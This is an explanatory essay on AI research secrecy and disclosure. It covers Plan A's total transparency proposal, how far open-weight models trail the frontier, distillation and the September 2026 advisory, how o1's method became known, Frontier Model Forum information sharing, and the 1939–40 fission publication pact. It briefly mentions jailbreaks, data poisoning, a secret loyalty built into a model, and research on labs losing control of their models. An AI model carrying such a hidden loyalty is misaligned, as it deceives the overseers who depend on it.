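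These laws leave much of the decision with the lab. In California, a developer can redact part of a published document to protect a trade secret or public safety. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The state can't check every redaction as it happens, but if a developer hid an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret, the full version would be evidence of that.

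The same system could handle dangerous research. A lab would have to report a result to officials in full, but it could give the public only a short description and keep the method from its rivals. This would let officials find out which labs already had the method, though it would not stop another lab from publishing it.

### Plan A and total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, would go much further towards disclosure. In July 2026 it published *Plan A*, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI development together. Each country could then take time to make its systems safe without worrying that the other was rushing ahead. The plan's central mechanism is total research transparency, which would let each country see all of the other's AI research. The two could then discuss anything that worried them and perhaps agree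 to ban it.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) presents the idea as a radical one. Roughly speaking, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, including training code, designs and charts of how performance grows with computing power, and could run any experiment that a researcher could run. The plan would keep model weights secure, even from the researchers, and would protect customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

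Cotra likes the idea partly because METR had trouble producing a report on the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. METR had to show in advance that each question was closely connected to that risk. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form other than English, and all four participating companies said they did not use such designs. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed a problem that nobody had thought of. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had provided. When METR could talk to more people, they raised many new considerations.

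With total transparency, outside scientists could examine companies' work before deciding what mattered. Cotra thinks they would agree sooner on which practices were dangerous. Enforcement would be easier too, since anyone could see whether a company was following the rules. Researchers at rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to expose a company that followed the wording of a vague rule but not its purpose. Transparency would also make it much harder for a company to build a secret loyalty into a model that a government or army might come to depend on.

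Her account is good evidence that secrecy hinders outside safety research, because it describes obstacles that evaluators met. It is weaker evidence about the danger of giving everyone the same methods. Bostrom's argument that openness tightens a race would apply fully to Plan A if the countries kept racing, which the plan relies on their joint regulation to prevent. If the agreement collapsed after two years of sharing, each country would have the other's best methods and neither would have much of a lead to use for safety work. People outside the agreement could learn the methods, so governments would also need to control who had enough computing power to use them.

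Cotra calls the proposal "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up most of the value of their intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cooperation between the two countries has so far been much more modest. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each country would learn about some accidents through it but would not gain access to the other's research.

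Cotra expects a more limited system of outside auditors, and says METR's job is to develop a prototype. She particularly favors assessments by people working inside the companies. Such auditors could study a lab's methods without revealing them to its rivals, which removes the main commercial objection to Plan A. But only a few people would see the research, and Cotra warns that anything short of total transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust powerful AI systems.

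## How long withheld methods stay out of rivals' hands

A lab that withholds a method on its own gains time only until its rivals get the method some other way. Withholding the paper achieves little if that takes weeks, but a delay of years could let the lab do a great deal of safety work before anyone catches up. The best-documented recent case is the training behind o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Rivals had similar models within two to four months, and one of them then published how it had built its own. A method that never appears in a product may stay secret much longer, but nobody can say how much longer because outsiders rarely hear of such methods.

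### How far behind the followers are

Outsiders cannot see when a company's researchers learn a method, so most estimates compare finished models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from the day each major open-weight model became available for download to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

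By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Other releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

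Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months on its index since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap on a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest among open-weight models, at 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the cyber gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

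| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model against closed models, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese against US models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, at the release of two recent open models | 4 to 7 months |

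The measured gap varies considerably with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, compared with the general average of 4. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that all these figures give the time since the leader was where the follower is now. A lab deciding whether to withhold a method needs a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position.

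### Methods, computing power and data

A model's performance depends on computing power and data as well as methods. Leading US labs have far more computing power than most of their followers. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

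Suppose that each year better methods triple what a leading lab gets from each chip, as Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated, and the lab also triples its computing power. Together, these gains amount to a ninefold yearly improvement. A rival with the same computing power but year-old methods would then be six months behind. So would a rival with the latest methods but a third of the computing power. Someone comparing test scores could not tell the two rivals apart, even though secrecy had held back only the first.

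On the same assumptions, a rival with the latest methods and a tenth of the computing power would be just over a year behind. Most of the gaps in the table are smaller, possibly because followers use their chips more efficiently, learn from the leaders' models, or do better on tests than in real work. Budgets may also exaggerate the difference in computing power, because a company can concentrate what it has on one model. Whatever the reason, a three-month gap doesn't show that a withheld method stays out of rivals' hands for three months.

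A lab that learns a method today still has to train a model with it, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months, so its researchers could know the method long before its test scores improve. Comparing scores could therefore overstate how long a method stays out of rivals' hands. It could also understate that time, because the comparisons cover only public models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

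Two DeepSeek models give a rough idea of how much a single method can matter. Using an older Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found the widest gap, 9.8 months, at V3 in December 2024. Less than a month later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same underlying model with extra training in reasoning, and Raschka puts it only 130 days behind. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different indexes, but computing power can hardly explain a change that fast.

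### Researchers who leave and spies who get in

A lab can embargo a paper, but researchers who leave still remember the methods in it. By Zeki Data's count, most of the researchers and engineers who recently left Google DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to hand over documents or code, but can't easily stop them from steering new colleagues away from an idea that failed at their last lab, which may save months of work.

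Some employers slow this down with noncompete agreements. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind held some of its British staff to noncompetes of up to a year. California, where several leading labs have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompetes.

Knowledge probably moves faster between American labs than from them to China. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, and notes that most Chinese researchers who join US institutions stay there. Researchers join leading labs as well as leave them, so a leading lab also gains know-how from other labs. The number of hires doesn't measure how much knowledge moved with them. Measuring that would require knowing which projects a researcher had worked on and what the new employer did differently afterwards.

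Theft is even harder to observe, because the victim may not know it happened. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied files on Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them while setting up a company in China.

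These cases show that both outsiders and insiders can access secrets. Neither shows that a rival trained a better model as a result, and Ding's files mostly concerned hardware and infrastructure rather than training methods. We also know only about thefts that were detected, so we can't infer from these cases how common theft is.

### Finding the method again

Rivals may also work out a withheld method for themselves. Measuring how long this takes accurately requires knowing when each group made the discovery, and a group that kept its method secret rarely says. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is an exception. In 1997 it revealed that in 1973 one of its mathematicians, Clifford Cocks, had devised essentially the encryption system now called RSA. Three researchers at MIT independently invented the system in 1977 and made it public. The method had therefore stayed secret for four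 years, in a field with far fewer researchers than AI has now.

Unlike the MIT researchers, who did not know that anyone had succeeded before them, an AI lab's rivals usually know of its success because the lab sells the result. Managers who have seen a breakthrough work will put people and computing power into copying it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon beat once one man had shown it was possible.

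The response to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, shows how far a small group can get from an outline of a method. DeepMind demonstrated the system at a competition in late 2020 and described its design only in outline. Academics led by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington then built RoseTTAFold. Both teams published on 15 July 2021, about seven months after the demonstration. On Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and it may have used about half the computing power.

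The academics recovered much of the advance in seven months, but not all of it. DeepMind then disclosed the rest in its own paper, so nobody knows how long the academics would have needed to work it out themselves.

### Learning from a lab's own products

When a company withholds a method but sells the resulting model, rivals can still study the model, for example by measuring how fast it runs. Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Rivals can also try to get a model to reveal how it reasons. According to Fast Company Middle East, one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out what made it work so well. The number of prompts isn't evidence that the actor learned anything about how Google had trained the model.

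In distillation, a rival asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it does not need to understand the withheld method. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this openly in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how they selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that a developer who relied too much on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

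Distillation can require little data. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into other models with about 4 billion tokens (word fragments). Smaller models learned less. On a mathematics competition for American school students, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs by several times, but doubts it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model probably still has to learn by trial and error.

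### The September 2026 advisory

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and sent requests through grey-market intermediaries to get round regional bans. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. They recommend that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share information about the campaigns with each other.

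DeepSeek's use of about 4 billion tokens suggests that billions would be enough to matter. But the agencies published no estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would have been without those tokens. The advisory's dates are also puzzling. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, GPT-5 came out that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they do not say so, and Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside their dates.

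The advisory also states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 became public on about 9 June 2026, and journalists were covering Kimi K3 by 23 July. If Moonshot had no earlier access, it had at most about six weeks to collect and use the data, which is enough time to refine a nearly finished model but hardly enough to build one.

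Informed people disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the claims about Kimi K3, though they spoke two months before the advisory. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. China's commerce ministry also said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

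The answer matters for closing alone, because withholding papers does not prevent distillation. To prevent it, a lab has to restrict access to its model, and even then a competitor may sell one that is nearly as good. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models were publicly available. Z.ai could not have bought ordinary access to Mythos Preview. But OpenAI had also released GPT-5.5 in April, with a cyber score only three points lower, and the advisory lists it among the models that Z.ai distilled. Anthropic's restriction may therefore have made little difference to Z.ai.

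tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into what comes from China's own chips, talent and data and what comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. They are interested in what would happen if American companies slowed down, but the same division applies to withholding. Chinese labs that depended mainly on American models would keep improving while those models were on sale, whatever happened to American papers. Labs that depended mainly on their own research would not miss either very much.

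### What DeepSeek and Moonshot publish

Two of the companies in the advisory have also published much of what American labs withhold. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 gives the model's size (671 billion parameters, with 37 billion used for each token), the amount of training text and the number of chip-hours, all of which OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. The V3 report also describes the architecture in detail, including a way to compress the information the model keeps in memory as it reads, which makes it cheaper to run. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. The three agencies call the figure misleading because it also leaves out the cost of distilled data.

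Moonshot published a report in January 2025 on how it had trained Kimi k1.5 to reason. Six months later, its report on Kimi K2 explained a new training algorithm that kept a trillion-parameter model stable. A competitor could test either method without hiring anyone from Moonshot.

Neither company publishes everything. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe. Anyone repeating the training must first collect comparable data, which may take longer than understanding the paper. The companies could also stop publishing. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba, which releases many open models, keeps its best ones closed.

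While they continue, a method that a US lab withholds may become public as soon as a Chinese lab finds it.

### How o1's training became public knowledge

OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. It also said that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It withheld the details of the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

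| Date | Days after o1-preview | Event |
|---|---:|---|
| February 2024 | – | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in a paper on mathematics |
| 12 September 2024 | 0 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| 20 November 2024 | 69 | DeepSeek offers a preview of R1 online and shows users its reasoning |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek releases R1's weights and a paper on its training; Moonshot publishes its report on Kimi k1.5 |
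| 17 September 2025 | 370 | *Nature* publishes a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper |

The method in DeepSeek's paper was surprisingly simple. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the researchers gave their base model problems with answers that a computer could check. The model answered each problem several times, and each answer earned points for a correct result and for setting out the reasoning in the right format. GRPO then trained the model to favor answers that scored above the group's average. The model's score on the school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1 itself, the researchers started with a small set of worked examples and added further rounds of training. The paper also described two approaches that had failed, which could save other researchers from trying them.

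Within days, Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild the training code and data that DeepSeek had left out. In the *Nature* version, DeepSeek's researchers responded to the suspicion that R1 had simply copied o1. They wrote that they had not deliberately trained the base model on other models' output, but that the web text in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The three agencies' account contradicts theirs.

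OpenAI's method therefore stayed secret for between 69 and 130 days after the product came out, if DeepSeek's method resembles it. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the resemblance, because OpenAI has never published its method. DeepSeek reproduced the ability but may have used a different method.

Counting from the release also understates how long the method stayed secret. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Q*, which later became o1. OpenAI had been working on the idea for at least ten months before the o1 preview, and DeepSeek's paper appeared about fourteen months after the Reuters report. For most of that time, rivals had only rumours about the method.

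Other labs may have needed much less than 69 days. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks of the announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, anyone judging by Anthropic's public models would have overestimated by about five months how long it took to reproduce the approach.

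### A six-month embargo with fast and slow rediscovery

Suppose a lab finishes a new training method and publishes it six months later, as DeepMind does with some of its papers. One rival is working on the same problem. The lab's lead is the time it has the method and the rival does not.

| Rival's own rediscovery | Lead if the lab publishes at once | Lead with a six-month embargo | Lead if the lab never publishes |
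|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After 3 months | 0 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| After 12 months | 0 months | 6 months | 12 months |

If a rival needs three months to work out a method independently, a six-month embargo gives the lab a three-month lead, and so would permanent secrecy. If the rival needs twelve months, the embargo gives the lab a six-month lead, which ends when it publishes, while permanent secrecy would give it twelve. A lab that thought the two cases equally likely would expect a lead of 4.5 months from the embargo and 7.5 from never publishing.

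Both labs still have to train a model with the method. If training takes each of them three months, the lab's lead in models is the same as its lead in methods, which is three months in the fast case and six in the slow one. If the lab has more computing power than its rival, it might finish training sooner and extend its lead a little.

The fast case changes if the rival begins work only when it sees the lab's product. Say the lab releases its model in month three and the rival takes three more months to work out the method. The embargo ends just as the rival succeeds, so the lab keeps the method to itself for the full six months. If the lab instead kept the model internal until month nine, the rival would learn the method from the paper three months before seeing the product. With the month-three release, though, the rival could use distillation to narrow the gap between the models sooner.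 If it collected answers from the product in month four and trained on them, it might have a competitive model by month five without knowing how the lab's method worked.

The number of rivals also matters. A lab with several rivals should plan around the fastest, especially if that one is likely to publish. Suppose nine rivals would need a year to find the method, but a tenth finds it in three months and immediately posts a paper. All ten then have the method after three months, and the last three months of the lab's six-month embargo only delay credit for its own researchers.

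## Whether voluntary agreements among competitors hold

A lab that expects a rival to find and publish the same method could ask the rival to withhold it too. If the rival agreed, each lab would depend on the other to keep its promise. No group of frontier labs has publicly made such a promise about capability research, so the evidence has to come from narrower agreements among labs and from nuclear physicists who tried to keep their results unpublished in 1939 and 1940.

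### What an agreement to withhold needs

The labs must first agree on what they will withhold. A promise to withhold "dangerous research" would mean little, because a lab that wanted to publish something could decide it was harmless. A list of subjects, such as methods that make a model better at designing pathogens, is easier to apply but may omit new dangers.

Each lab also needs a way to tell whether the others are keeping their word. A published paper is an obvious breach, though nobody can undo it. It is harder to detect a private leak, such as a researcher describing the method to a friend at another company. If that company then trained a better model, the other labs could not easily tell whether it had received the method or rediscovered it.

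The penalty for breaking the agreement must also outweigh what a lab gains by breaking it, and it must be heavier when a breach is hard to detect. If a private leak is worth 1 unit to a lab and has a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty has to be above 10 units. Labs acting without a government have few penalties. They can expel a member, stop sharing information with it or criticise it in public, but a lab that is well ahead may not mind.

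Finally, few capable companies can be outside the agreement. Suppose each company that knows a method has a 2% chance of revealing it in any month. The secret has a 62% chance of lasting a year if two labs know it, 30% if five labs do, and 9% if five companies outside the agreement know it too. A very good agreement might reduce the members' risk to almost nothing, but the five outsiders alone would bring the chance down to 30%.

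### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, partly to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined later. The members did not sign an agreement on sharing until March 2025, and it is voluntary and narrow. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle what the agreement would cover and arrange legal protections.

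It covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data).
- **Threats:** who is trying to break into or manipulate frontier models, and how.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

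The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that all six members were party to what he called a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). So far the members have shared this information only with each other. They plan to try sharing it with other frontier companies and are exploring how to share some of it with governments.

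The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows a company to use the information it receives for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including testing models, detecting attacks, strengthening safeguards and doing safety research. For instance, a lab may create training data to fix a known safety gap, but it may not use a competitor's warning to make its own model better at hacking.

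The public knows little about how the members use the agreement. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May the Forum added that this had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It did not say how many exchanges had taken place or give an example of a flaw that one company had fixed because another reported it. The full agreement is not public, and a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not find out how, or whether, anyone would enforce it.

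### Sharing more inside the group

The agreement mostly increases what members disclose to one another. The Forum has not announced any rule requiring members to withhold papers, so a lab can tell the other five about a jailbreak and also publish it. Some of the Forum's early briefings covered material that members had already published, namely OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models and several jailbreaks from Anthropic.

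A private channel could still change what labs publish. A lab that has already warned its main competitors may see less need to warn everyone else, and the Forum plans to develop safety tools that it considers too sensitive to release publicly. But without the channel, a lab might have told nobody. The commenter on the Forum suggests that a lab's lawyers and communications staff would more readily approve sharing sensitive safety research with other labs than publishing it, because sharing carries less risk of bad publicity. In that case, the channel would help other labs without reducing what the public learns.

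The limits on use are hard to enforce. Suppose a lab warns the others that a certain kind of training made its model much better at finding flaws in software. A competitor may use the warning to test its own models, but its researchers cannot forget what they have read. If the competitor tried the same training two months later, it could say its own staff had thought of it. A cautious lab would therefore describe the dangerous ability but leave out the training method, which is what an agreement to withhold capability research would cover.

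Members can also fail to share, and the others would rarely know. Because sharing is voluntary, a lab that keeps a flaw to itself may not be breaking the agreement. The Forum acknowledges that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value if companies fear competitive disadvantage, legal liability or punishment by regulators. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

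All six companies were still party to the agreement more than a year after signing it, which is some evidence that competitors can keep a narrow promise. But keeping this promise requires little sacrifice. Each member gives up the exclusive use of some information about attacks and gets similar information from the five others. Under an agreement to withhold research, a lab would have to give up credit for its work and trust the others to do the same.

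### Testing each other's models and catching distillers

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, a step beyond exchanging warnings. That August, both companies published what they found, including faults in each other's models. Felstead argues that labs can use such tests to find blind spots peculiar to one company.

The exercise avoided most of the problems that an agreement to withhold research would face. It had only two parties, and each could easily see whether the other had done its share. Neither had to reveal how it trained its models, since a tester only needs to use them. The exercise shows that close competitors can accept public criticism from each other, but it doesn't show that either would withhold a discovery for the other's sake.

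In April 2026 labs began pooling information for a more commercial purpose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to help detect distillation that broke their terms of service. The Star's reprint, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), reports that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

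Each lab can see only its own customers' accounts. A distiller that OpenAI has blocked might move to Claude or Gemini, so a warning from OpenAI could save the other labs some time. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit each year, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. A lab that kept its warnings to itself might let a distiller copy a competitor, but the resulting cheap model would take customers from every lab. The labs therefore have good reason to keep sharing warnings even if nobody can punish them for stopping.

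This cooperation may protect the value of withheld methods by hindering distillation. But the labs are exchanging information about people outside the group, and none of them has to give up a paper, a product or a customer it wants.

### Promises without penalties

On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He compared this to cooperation among airlines and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The article gives no terms, so it is unclear whether the companies had made promises to each other or only held talks. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers soon cited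 Lehane's statement in an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow development, so labs may be even less willing to describe such work in future.

The same three companies also want to create a safety standards body without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the body as modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

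FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is serious because US law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to belong to it. But an AI company that left the new body could keep selling its models. The auditors might help detect violations if members let them read unpublished research, but the reported plans do not mention research disclosure.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. If an outside auditor found that a company had broken its commitments under the accord, the company would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

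### Physicists try to keep fission quiet

From 1935, Leo Szilard, the physicist who later urged Enrico Fermi to keep his graphite measurements secret, wanted an agreement to withhold research. He suspected that a neutron striking an atomic nucleus might release more neutrons, which would strike other nuclei in a chain reaction. He feared someone could use this to make a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found secrecy in science alien. They also thought the chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard had in mind at the time.

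In January 1939 Szilard, then in New York, learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. If each split, or fission, released enough neutrons, a chain reaction was possible after all. He asked Fermi, at Columbia University, to help keep further work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst.

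Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong nuclear physics group in Paris. He explained the danger and said he might send a cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's group assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. In March the group published a paper in *Nature* showing that fission releases neutrons.

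Fermi's and Szilard's groups had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, wanted to keep the papers from being published. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to delay publication.

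When the French paper reached New York, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the average number of neutrons each fission released, which would help show whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He also thought Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results if the Americans kept withholding theirs, because they could read his work while he could not read theirs. A lab that restricts disclosure alone today has the same advantage over a rival that publishes.

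Szilard and his friends now made a more detailed proposal to Joliot's group. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would show who had made each discovery first. The journals would delay printing for an open-ended period, during which cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts only among themselves.

Many people quickly agreed to the secrecy plan. Two leading British physicists promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such important results secret, but went along with the attempt. A group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, could direct other authors to the organisers, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office.

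Joliot's group refused. Weart sets out several reasons that its members later recalled. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle. The group thought that a bomb was many years away but that nuclear power might come sooner, and feared that it would struggle to raise money for this work if others published first. It also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. Even if every laboratory kept its promise, manuscripts circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

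The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, gives a simpler explanation. It attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, apparently because the letter was sent before all the Americans had joined the agreement. If so, Joliot mistook a problem of timing for a sign that the Americans would not honor it.

In April the French published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number made a chain reaction look possible. The Columbia papers came out the same month, and the German physicist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to their country's War Office about the military importance of the latest nuclear research. By the end of the year, physicists around the world had published nearly a hundred papers on fission.

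### The review committee of 1940

American physicists tried again after war began in Europe. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed to a division of the US National Research Council that a committee oversee publication in all American scientific journals. By late April, scientists advising the US government had heard that a large part of a leading research institute in Berlin was working on uranium.

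The committee began work that spring. If an editor doubted that a paper on fission was safe to publish, he sent it to Breit, who usually passed it to the other members of a small subcommittee. They decided whether the paper should appear, and Breit told the editor. Although no law required anyone to take part, Smyth called the arrangement very successful and congratulated American scientists on their complete cooperation.

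The committee did not stop every important paper. In June 1940, while it was still new, the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists on element 93, an important step towards the discovery of plutonium. British scientists objected to its publication. The committee did stop other important papers, including one by the Princeton physicist Louis Turner about obtaining atomic energy from the common form of uranium. Turner told Szilard that the paper seemed too speculative to do any harm, but that someone else should judge, and he withheld it. He had seen that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for a bomb, and that element was later used in the weapon dropped on Nagasaki.

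An agreement that let each author decide what was dangerous would probably have missed Turner's paper. The committee had experts who could look at each case, so it did not need a complete definition of dangerous research. It also caught papers before publication, when the results could still be withheld.

Authors who delayed publication could still receive credit later. According to Inference (2021), Berkeley researchers who discovered plutonium in December 1940 submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear in print until after the war. APS News (2024) describes 1940s correspondence in which three leading physicists discussed when to publish the papers the journal had held back.

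The government soon strengthened the arrangement. According to the Nuclear Museum, Vannevar Bush, who headed a new federal research committee from June 1940, blocked further articles on uranium. Over the next few years most American physicists went to work on military projects, and Smyth says the number of papers needing review fell almost to zero. So the voluntary system worked well, but it had to last only a short time without government support.

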